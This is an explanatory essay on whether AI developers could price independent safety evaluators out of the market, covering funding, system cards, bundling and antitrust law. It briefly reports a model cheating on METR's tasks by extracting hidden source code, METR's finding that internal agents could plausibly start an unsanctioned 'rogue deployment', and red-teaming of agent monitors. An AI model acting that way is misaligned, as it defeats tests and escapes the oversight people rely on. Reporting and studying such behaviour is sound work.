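# Could AI developers price independent safety evaluators out of the market?

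## Who tests AI models for safety, and who pays

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models (including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), themselves run most of the tests they report, and they absorb the expense into the general cost of making a model. Outside organisations also test models, but they have to find money for staff and computing, and they need the developer's permission to test anything that isn't public. Governments and developers have recently begun to rely on these organisations as a check on the industry, so it matters whether they can stay in business when developers test their own models at no visible charge and control everyone else's access.

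### What an evaluation produces

Most evaluations reach the public in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included a test of whether the model could do AI research. The model completed two of three tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to the newsletter essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Readers can learn little from a score on so few tasks until somebody judges what it means for the decision to release.

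Evaluating a model can take a lot of judgement, as an outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, gave the model a series of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are excluded (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach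 the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules.

The buyer of an evaluation therefore gets some numbers and an opinion about them, and a tester's interests could do the most harm by swaying the opinion. Evaluations also go out of date, so every release renews the demand for them. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version of a model needs review when the developer deploys an updated one.

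An audit is a bigger undertaking than a model evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper calls for auditors to have deep access to the company's non-public information. An audit can include a model evaluation, but the auditor would also look at, for example, how the company guards its models against theft or makes safety decisions.

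### Three buyers

Developers need evaluations mainly to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Their own staff already have the model, logs and computers, and can test without negotiating a contract. Outside evaluators may have skills that the developer lacks, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says they can help "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Developers largely decide for themselves whether to use them. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the passage, gave OpenAI a score of 25% for its commitments to have third parties replicate its tests.

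Kalkar and colleagues describe two arrangements for outside evaluations. The developer either agrees to an evaluation for which the evaluator must find its own funding, or commissions and pays for one. The developer sets the terms in both cases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

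A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. It wants to know whether the model is safe for that particular use, and the answer can differ between uses of the same model. Kalkar and colleagues contrast screening job applicants, which may call for independent verification, with drafting emails, which may not. A deployer can pay its own staff or an outside firm to test the model, but few deployers can get the information from the developer that a proper test in their own setting would need. They can instead read the system card, a safety evaluation supplied free by the company selling the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice when organisations decide whether to adopt a model, in part because it takes no computing.

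The public, and governments on its behalf, want assurance about the risks AI poses to people who never bought it. This is the hardest demand to turn into revenue, because people benefit from a warning whether or not they helped pay for it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists four ways to get such tests made: a government can develop them, work with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the job to AI companies. Taxpayers fund the government work. Donors fund a good part of the rest, including one of the more ambitious examples to date, the Frontier Risk Report. For that report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress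 Report*, 2026). Where the law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028, the developer pays for assurance meant for the public.

### What evaluators live on

Outside evaluators differ more in their sources of income than in their methods. Nonprofits depend mostly on grants and donations. METR, for instance, is funded by foundations, individuals, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, who measure use of their models in tokens. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can therefore still depend on them for an expensive resource.

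Funding for the nonprofits has grown fast and comes from a small number of funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy expects its giving to rise from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the developer's own nonprofit, gave nothing in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026, which makes philanthropy harder to distinguish from developer money. These totals cover all AI safety work, and evaluation gets only a part. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to let the evaluation sector grow as large as the task requires.

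Commercial testing firms charge fees to developers or deployers, and sometimes rely on investors' money while they grow. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists venture capital and corporate investors among the funders, along with foundations and government agencies. Consultancies also charge fees, but evaluation is one of many services they sell, and they may do other work for the same clients. They can invest far more than a nonprofit can. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need customers, but they do need politicians to give them a budget and, for unreleased models, some cooperation from developers.

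### Who appears in the system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outside organisations did the other 166 or so, a little over two per card, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. In some cases, a developer had funded the outside evaluator that was helping it.

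Funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if money were allocated among evaluators at random. If a large funder changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose income at once. Evaluators might also come to share a large funder's view of which risks are worth testing for, although the study's funding map cannot show whether this happens.

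The 68% is a share of citations, so it could be too high or too low as a measure of who does the work. A three-week study by outsiders and an automated test that ran overnight each count once. Developers also write the cards, and they can leave out outside evaluations and their own internal tests.

The map contains only what evaluators and funders make public, so undisclosed funding mostly makes evaluators look more independent than they are. An evaluator and a developer may both leave a payment unmentioned, a pooled fund can hide its original donors, and free model access may not be listed as income. The share of outside evaluators with developer backing is therefore a minimum. Disclosing this support in each evaluation report would partly fix the problem. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that includes the auditor's identity, the resources the auditor had access to, and the safeguards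 on the integrity of the process.

### Where outsiders do most of the work

The balance looks very different for social impact, which covers subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental effects. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 were developers' comparisons of their own models with other companies'. The researchers scored every report and source for detail on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

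Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap held for all seven subjects in a regression, with log-odds ratios between −2.22 and −4.66, which means the odds of reaching a higher level of detail were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for a developer's report. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the sample. They searched for third-party work on exactly these subjects and, among papers, kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they included release reports regardless of what they covered. A high score also doesn't mean the tests were good, because the scores measure how fully a source describes its tests.

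Even allowing for that, the team's September 2025 interviews with ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers point the same way. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impact because the subject had become sensitive, and such reporting did fall sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Academics and nonprofits filled many of the gaps, largely because testing for bias takes little more than ordinary access to a model. But only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders could add almost nothing because the companies hold that information.

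The study left out joint evaluations by bodies such as METR and UK AISI because they covered subjects outside its scope, such as biosecurity. It therefore does not contradict the ICML map. Outsiders publish many evaluations where public access is enough and developers see little commercial reason to test. They are a minority in the cards, where developers choose what to cite and much of the testing concerns unreleased models.

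### What an evaluation costs

Prices are hard to find. Developers typically give access to private information through bespoke contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. Staff time is easier to establish. In March 2026 one METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. METR's *Updates* describes both exercises, which found new vulnerabilities. In these two cases, a useful but narrow piece of work took three to six person-weeks.

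A full audit would take a much larger team. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that the auditors need to match the developers role for role, and that nobody can audit a role missing from the audit team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports this view and a shortage of qualified auditors.

Computing is the other large cost. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, $600,000 for computing in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists another $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for general support that October. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A price per evaluation can't be calculated from either organization's funding, because the money also pays for research, incident investigations and building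 new tests.

Those new tests are a recurring cost. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own task suite, and an evaluator in that position has to write longer and harder tasks before it can measure the next model properly. Much of the spending therefore comes before any particular evaluation begins. Time is also short. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround, which favours whoever already has a team and tools ready, usually the developer.

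### Free, below cost and independent

A developer's internal tests look free to everyone else because model sales or investors have already paid for them. Economists use the term "cross-subsidy" for using the profit from one product to sell another below cost, as when a printer maker sells printers at a loss and earns the money back on ink. The practice isn't necessarily sinister, and car makers also pay for crash tests out of the price of cars.

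Bundling means selling two products together for one price, so that the second appears to be free. For example, hotel guests pay for breakfast through the room rate, so a café across the street has to compete with a meal that seems free. An outside evaluator is in much the same position when it competes with a system card that comes with the model.

Predatory pricing is a narrower charge, in which a company sells below cost to make rivals leave, hoping to gain more once they have gone. For example, an airline might cut fares on one route until a small competitor gives up, then raise them. A low price alone does not establish predatory pricing. There must also be a later gain that the rival's survival would have prevented. For an AI developer, that gain might be looser scrutiny instead of higher prices.

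An independent evaluator can deliver bad news and still pay its staff the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues ask for more, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they assess. Legal terms can also limit independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on private information. OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but METR still warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust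 formal oversight.

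## The case that developers can undercut independent evaluators

A developer can take customers from an independent evaluator that does good work, even without meaning to. It can publish results that make a second test look unnecessary, or give deployers free testing tools. It also controls much of the evaluator's costs through access, usage fees and deadlines. These pressures compound, because an evaluator that has lost customers must spread each new expense over fewer of them.

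### When the developer has already tested

A deployer can read the developer's results in the system card for free on release day. An outside test takes more time and money and covers many of the same risks. A deployer that would have paid $60,000 for the only available test may pay much less for a second one, because it is paying only for what the second test adds.

The outside test may also be weaker, for reasons the developer controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product, whose safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on how fast they can send requests may also leave them with too few results for statistical significance. The developer's staff can switch the safeguards off and repeat a test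 as often as they like, so a buyer who cared only about technical quality might sensibly prefer the developer's version.

Even evaluators with early access sometimes rely on in-house results, as METR did with OpenAI's test scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sceptical deployer could ask what the outside evaluation added. It added METR's judgement of those scores, and Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders who see internal results can find blind spots and badly set danger thresholds. In-house testing therefore competes with evaluators but also gives them material to assess. It competes most directly on routine tests, where the method is settled and interpretation adds little.

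Many deployers may never need an independent test in addition to the developer's own. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, and they cite a survey in which respondents found independent verification useful mainly for high-risk uses. This makes the market for independent evaluators smaller even if developers offer no free testing.

### Testing tools for nothing

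The best-documented case of a developer moving into the testing business is OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes software for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March and planned to make automated security testing "a native part" of Frontier, its platform for businesses that build and run AI agents. A business that uses Frontier would then have a testing tool from the company whose models it is testing. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

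Promptfoo had 23 staff, 130,000 monthly active users, and teams using it at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, according to its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other companies' models. The free edition includes all the basic evaluation features and up to 10,000 attack requests a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. Paying customers get continuous monitoring, shared dashboards, higher limits and professional support.

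Promptfoo started out as free software two years before its sale to OpenAI, so OpenAI did not cut the price of testing to zero. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products, ten of them open source. NVIDIA, Microsoft, the Chinese technology company Tencent and the taxpayer-funded UK AISI each give one away. Of the six commercial products, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, and its more expensive listed plan costs $1,499 a month, or about $18,000 a year. An evaluator that sells only automated attacks would face this competition no matter who owned Promptfoo.

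OpenAI has also run free evaluations for its customers. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, customers who agreed to share their evaluations got up to seven free runs a week, and OpenAI could use the data to inform future evaluation and training. That may suit a company checking a chatbot, but an independent evaluator has more to lose, because a test is much less useful once a model may have trained on the questions. In the forum post *What does 7 Free Weekly Evals actually mean?*, a doctoral researcher also reported being charged about $1,000 in unexpected fees and being unable to see how many free runs remained.

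In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told users that it would shut down this product, Evals, on 30 November and recommended Promptfoo instead. A company trying to lock deployers into its own tests would be unlikely to recommend Promptfoo, which they can run on their own computers and use to test competitors' models. But OpenAI now owns Promptfoo and could start charging for features that are now free.

### Who buys the testing firms

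Most of the other buyers don't develop frontier models. Red Hat, a business-software company, bought the model-testing firm Chatterbox Labs in December 2025. Anaconda, which sells tools for programmers, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which tests AI systems before deployment, and Fiddler, which monitors them mostly afterwards. The reported prices were $95 million and $400 million (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026).

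Those high prices are evidence that free tools had not ruined the market. The buyers evidently expect businesses to pay for testing when it is part of a larger security product. But this is also bundling, which suggests that a firm selling only tests may find it hard to stay separate even if no developer undercuts it. A security company has less reason than a developer to rate a model too favorably, so the sale to CrowdStrike compromises independence less than the sale to OpenAI.

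OpenAI may buy another company. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks with Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

### Making an outsider's work more expensive

A company can also harm competitors by making their work more expensive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Developers can do this to evaluators in several ways, some of which follow from ordinary commercial terms.

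Usage fees give developers their simplest advantage. Promptfoo's free software sends its questions to a model, and the user normally pays the model's provider for the answers. A developer testing its own model pays only for the computing, whereas an outsider without free credits pays the list price, which includes the developer's profit. Evaluators outside rich countries can be at a further disadvantage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models cost more per useful answer in languages with little training data, and prices in US dollars add exchange-rate risk.

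Free credits remove the fee, but the provider can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues examined who designed the tests in 12 African evaluation projects and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access. They counted grants as under the evaluator's control and provider credits as only partly so. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. This is partly by definition, because the team counted freedom from the risk of losing access as part of independence. The risk still creates a real expense, because a careful evaluator would keep money in reserve in case the credits stopped.

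Short deadlines also raise an evaluator's costs. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. If a test takes four person-weeks, one employee can finish it in a month, but a one-week deadline requires four people who are all free on a date the developer picks. To have them available, the evaluator has to keep paying all four between releases, which costs more than paying for the test alone.

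Developers have legitimate reasons for many of these limits, though the limits cost evaluators the same whatever the reason. Charnock and colleagues note that some forms of deeper access could reveal a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator working for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The paper argues that temporary accounts, a dedicated liaison and other safeguards could probably address most of these problems.

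Developers also compete with evaluators for staff. In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the testing firm Virtue AI, along with other members of its team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta wanted help securing its agents, and the article contains no evidence that it meant to weaken a tester. But a small firm that loses three founders at once loses much of the expertise it sells, and other evaluators must offer higher pay to avoid similar losses.

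### An evaluator with 100 customers

A hypothetical evaluator spends $4 million a year on staff, computers and new tests, however many customers it has, plus $20,000 for each customer. With 100 deployers as customers, it must charge each one $60,000 to break even, of which $40,000 goes towards the fixed costs.

A developer then offers its own test free with the model, and 70 deployers accept. The fixed costs now fall on 30 customers, at about $133,000 each, so the break-even price rises to about $153,000. Some of the 30 may refuse to pay that much, which would raise the price for the rest.

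| Paying customers | Share of fixed costs | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 30 | $133,000 | $153,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $220,000 |

An evaluator that has lost customers has to raise its prices more to cover the same increase in costs. If it has to spend another $1 million a year on salaries to keep its staff, that adds $10,000 to each customer's bill when it has 100 customers and about $33,000 when it has 30.

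The developer already has the staff and tests, because it needed them for its own release. If serving each deployer costs it the same $20,000, free testing for all 70 costs $1.4 million a year. If each deployer spends $1 million a year on the model, that is 2% of the developer's $70 million in revenue from them. If half of that revenue is profit before the cost of testing, the developer recovers the cost by keeping three customers who would otherwise have left. A developer that had to build the tests from scratch would spend $5.4 million, still under 8% of the revenue. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity averages at least $200 million a year, more than 140 times the $1.4 million cost of free testing.

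An independent evaluator cannot match a price of zero by being more efficient, since even one with no fixed costs would have to charge $20,000. The developer can charge nothing because it earns its money elsewhere, as investment banks did when they supplied research below cost.

Some of the example's assumptions favor its conclusion. It assumes that 70 deployers regard a developer's test of its own model as good enough, which is the main point in dispute. It also assumes the evaluator has no other income. With 30 customers still paying $60,000 each, the evaluator would lose $2.8 million a year, which a donor could cover. Without a donor, it could keep the old price by cutting its fixed costs from $4 million to $1.2 million, but it would have to write far fewer new tests, and its work would come to resemble the developer's free test. Or the remaining 30 may be banks and hospitals willing to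 pay $153,000 each, in which case the evaluator would survive as a smaller, more expensive business.

The arithmetic also applies only to evaluators that sell to deployers. A free tool can't take customers from METR, which relies mainly on grants and donations. A nonprofit like METR is more vulnerable to limits on access, competition for staff, and donors deciding that the developer's own tests are enough.

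### Bundling as a barrier to entry

Economists have long debated when a company can use one product to keep rivals out of the market for another. Many once doubted that a monopolist could gain by doing so, reasoning that it can charge only so much in total and could collect the full amount through the price of its main product.

Michael Whinston found an exception in 1990. He considered a company with a monopoly in one product and a competitor in a second. If the monopolist commits to selling the two products only together, each customer who buys the second product elsewhere also takes away the profit on the first. The monopolist therefore sets a lower price for the pair and wins more customers. The competitor may then sell too little to cover its fixed costs and leave the market. A monopolist that could easily separate the products again would be less of a threat. Tests built into a platform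 such as Frontier come closer to a commitment than a temporary discount would.

In 2004 Barry Nalebuff showed that a bundle can keep a rival out without an especially low price. Suppose two products cost nothing to make, and the amounts buyers would pay for each are spread evenly between $0 and $1, with no relation between the two. If an established company charges 50 cents for each, a newcomer with an equally good version of one can charge slightly less, sell to half of all buyers and earn almost 25 cents per potential buyer. Now suppose the company sells only the pair, for $1. Most buyers who like both products take the bundle, which leaves the newcomer mainly with those who have little use for the other product. If the newcomer charges *p*, a fraction (1 − *p*)² of buyers choose its product, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*)² per potential buyer. It earns the most, about 15 cents, by charging 33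 cents and selling to 44% of buyers. Its income has fallen by about 40%, even though the established company charges the same for the pair as it did for the two products separately. A newcomer with fixed costs of 20 cents per potential buyer would have entered before the bundle but now stays out.

Evaluators are worse off than Nalebuff's newcomer in one respect. Some buyers in Nalebuff's analysis want only the second product, but hardly any deployer wants a safety test without an AI model to go with it.

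Whinston's analysis also contains the best economic objection to this argument. When a second product is useful only alongside a monopolist's own, the monopolist usually benefits from having good independent suppliers of it, because they make its own product more valuable. Car makers, for example, gain when drivers can find a good mechanic. Likewise, a hospital might pay more for a model that a trusted outsider has tested, so the developer would want independent evaluators to thrive.

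The objection weakens when the main product has rivals, as every leading model does. An evaluator that tests all of them helps deployers compare models and switch between them. A developer with a poor safety record could lose customers as a result, so it might prefer fewer such evaluators. The developer with the best record has an interest in there being more of them.

A developer may also give up income now to keep a deployer later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a developer sets its licence fee before a competitor arrives. Deployers learn how to adapt the developer's AI model as they use it, which makes them less willing to switch. When this effect is strong enough, the developer does best by charging a low fee at first and earning its return from the customers it keeps. The paper's model concerns licences, but free testing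 could work the same way if deployers built up tests and habits that were useful with only one company's AI models. In the paper's model, a developer also has more trouble keeping deployers who can take their experience with them. Promptfoo works with many providers' AI models, so it creates less lock-in than OpenAI's own Evals product did.

### Why predatory pricing law fits badly

A free test that costs $20,000 to supply looks like a clear case of predatory pricing. The legal analysis starts by comparing price with cost. In 1975 the American law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed treating a price as predatory if it was below the cost of producing one more unit. Because that cost is hard to measure, they suggested using average variable cost instead, which counts only the costs that rise with output. In the example, average variable cost is $20,000 per deployer.

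The European Court of Justice built on the same comparison in *AKZO* (1991). A chemicals company had cut prices in one market to drive a smaller competitor out of another market that mattered more to the company. When a dominant company charges less than its average variable cost, the court presumes an abuse. When the price covers average variable cost but not average total cost, which includes fixed costs, the company breaks the law if the price is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

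In *Brooke Group* (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court required the complaining company to show that its rival had priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. The rival would normally recoup them by raising prices after the competitor had left the market or stopped competing hard. European law doesn't require proof of recoupment.

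A price of zero is below any measure of cost, so a developer that gives tests away as a separate product fails the first part of each rule. But the developer can reply that it sells a model with a test included. In the example, the deployer pays $1 million for a package in which the test costs $20,000, and the price of the whole package may be far above its variable cost. The outcome then depends on whether a court treats the model and the test as one product or two. In Europe the evaluator would also have to show that the developer was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell competing models.

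Rules against below-cost pricing hardly apply when a developer tests its own model and publishes the results without selling a test, because there is no price to compare with the cost. The developer has done a job itself that it might have paid someone else to do, and the law leaves companies free to make that choice. A nonprofit evaluator that charges developers nothing can't point to a lost sale either.

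Recoupment would be just as hard to prove. A developer facing fewer evaluators might benefit by releasing models sooner or having fewer of its failures made public. Courts can estimate an overcharge on cigarettes, but they have no comparable way to put a dollar value on a dangerous flaw that nobody reported. Limits on access raise the separate legal question of whether a developer must deal with a competitor, which American courts rarely require. A developer could usually cite security as its reason for refusing.

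So the law would probably miss most of what worries people about undercutting. The absence of lawsuits is therefore little evidence either way about whether the harm is happening.

### Whether evaluators have lost work

No evaluator is clearly known to have lost work to a free substitute. The closest case is perhaps Haize Labs, a startup that did red teaming for leading developers and sold a testing platform to large companies. Beacon Software, a Canadian company that owns 45 smaller software businesses, bought it in September 2026. The team now works on AI for those businesses, so developers have one fewer outside firm to call on. But Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’: Haize Labs sold*, reports that Haize sold because its chief executive wanted to make AI useful to businesses outside the Fortune 500, and does not mention lost customers or free tools. Beacon did not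 disclose the terms.

The other cases don't supply the missing evidence. Virtue AI lost people, and Promptfoo was growing when OpenAI bought it. Dreadnode sold automated attacks in competition with several free products and still attracted a reported $95 million. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that a free tool will drive paid testers out of business.

This evidence is weaker against slower forms of undercutting. There is no record when a deployer reads the system card and never asks an outsider for a quote, or when nobody founds a testing firm because investors expect developers to give the product away. OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year, and many evaluators rely on grants or investors' money, which can hide a loss of customers for some time. Sale prices can also mislead, since a buyer may want a firm's engineers more than its testing business.

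Developers could gain from offering free tests without raising prices later. A free test may persuade a nervous customer to sign, and evaluations that customers share can help improve the next model. Developers get these benefits even if every independent evaluator prospers, so neither benefit gives them a reason to want evaluators gone. Weaker scrutiny is the only gain that requires evaluators to shrink or leave. Losing them would also put the developer at a disadvantage, because Charnock and colleagues expect outside results to raise the trust of governments, regulators and customers in its safety claims. The developer would benefit overall only if those groups kept accepting its own tests once nobody else was checking them.

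## The case that independence cannot be undercut

A developer that gives away safety tests still can't provide an outsider's opinion of its own model. Similarly, when a house seller offers a free survey, the seller's surveyor may be competent, but many buyers still pay for their own because they want the opinion of someone who doesn't profit from the sale. If deployers think the same way, a developer's test and an independent one are different products, and giving away the first won't necessarily take customers from the second.

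### Products that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. With a credence good, the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer may not be able to tell, even after using the product, whether it was the right one. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have worked.

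Safety evaluations have the same problem. A bank whose chatbot has caused no trouble for a year can't tell whether the model is safe or the bank has been lucky. It also can't tell how hard the testers looked for problems.

Sellers seem to take advantage of this kind of ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. An American government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways that explain some of the Swiss gap, but we would expect such a gap if sellers recommended less to people who knew more.

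Like a doctor who also owns the pharmacy, a developer assesses a model's risk and then sells the model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe separating doctors from pharmacies as a way to stop the profit on drugs from influencing prescriptions, and an independent evaluator offers a comparable separation. Unlike the doctor, who gains by finding too much illness, the developer gains by finding too little risk, because safeguards cost money and can delay a release.

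### When buyers can trust the seller

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive treatment fixes both. A dishonest expert can provide too little treatment or too much, or can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

Suppose a deployer needs either a routine safety review, which costs the seller $20,000, or an in-depth one, which costs the seller $100,000. The deployer has a 25% chance of needing the in-depth review and values an adequate review at $300,000. The seller decides which review is necessary and then carries it out. Even if the deployer can check which review it got, the seller's advice will depend on the profit it makes on each.

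| Price of routine review | Price of in-depth review | Seller's profit on each | Seller's advice | Deployer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $150,000 | $20,000 and $50,000 | Always in-depth | $150,000 |
| $60,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 and $20,000 | Always routine | $165,000 |
| $50,000 | $130,000 | $30,000 and $30,000 | Whichever is needed | $230,000 |

A deployer that knows the seller's costs can work out which prices make honest advice likely, and it will pay more to a seller that sets such prices. If the seller with equal profits raised both its prices by $50,000, the deployer would still gain $180,000 on average, more than under either of the other price lists. The seller would earn $80,000 per customer, so giving honest advice is its most profitable policy.

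Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market will solve the problem of fraud at no cost if three conditions hold. First, all customers must have the same chance of a major problem and value a solution equally. Second, a customer who gets a diagnosis must accept treatment from the same expert. Third, either liability must prevent an expert from providing the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one, or verifiability must prevent an expert from charging for a treatment it didn't provide.

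This result could be used to argue against independent evaluators. If its conditions held for AI, a deployer could trust the developer's own test and save the cost of a second one. The case for independence depends on at least some of those conditions failing, and there are good reasons to think they do.

Liability works in the model partly because customers notice when they get too little treatment, as when a repaired car still won't start. An AI model with a dangerous flaw may work well for months, and the harm may fall on someone who never bought it. A court would then have to connect that harm to a test the developer skipped. Clearer liability rules would give developers more reason to test honestly, but would also give deployers more reason to want evidence that stands up in court.

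The developer's tests are also hard to verify. A driver can ask the mechanic for the old part, but a deployer reading a system card usually can't check how carefully the developer ran a test or which results it left out. Honest behavior in the example also depends on a price signal, which free tests remove. The developer earns its profit on the model, so it gains more from a result that allows a sale than from one that delays it, and the deployer can't correct this by choosing a different price list.

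Deployers also differ in how likely they are to need an in-depth review, and they can get a second opinion. If the developer supplied only routine reviews, a quarter of deployers in the example would lose the $300,000 value of an adequate review and save the extra $80,000 cost of the in-depth one. The average loss across all deployers is $55,000, which is the most that a deployer should pay an outsider for accurate advice about which review it needs. For a deployer with a 50% chance of needing the in-depth review, that limit rises to $110,000. An outside evaluator charging $60,000 would therefore keep only the higher-risk deployer. Independence protects the evaluator from a free competitor only when the buyer's expected loss from getting the wrong review exceeds the evaluator's fee.

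### Trusting the outsider

An evaluator's own work is also a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main model excludes the possibility that experts differ in skill or put too little effort into diagnosis, but both are serious concerns in AI safety. An independent evaluator can still miss a dangerous capability. It may also see only what the developer chooses to show it, which Kalkar and colleagues, quoting another study, compare to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Such a review may be independent in legal form but give the buyer little more information than the system card.

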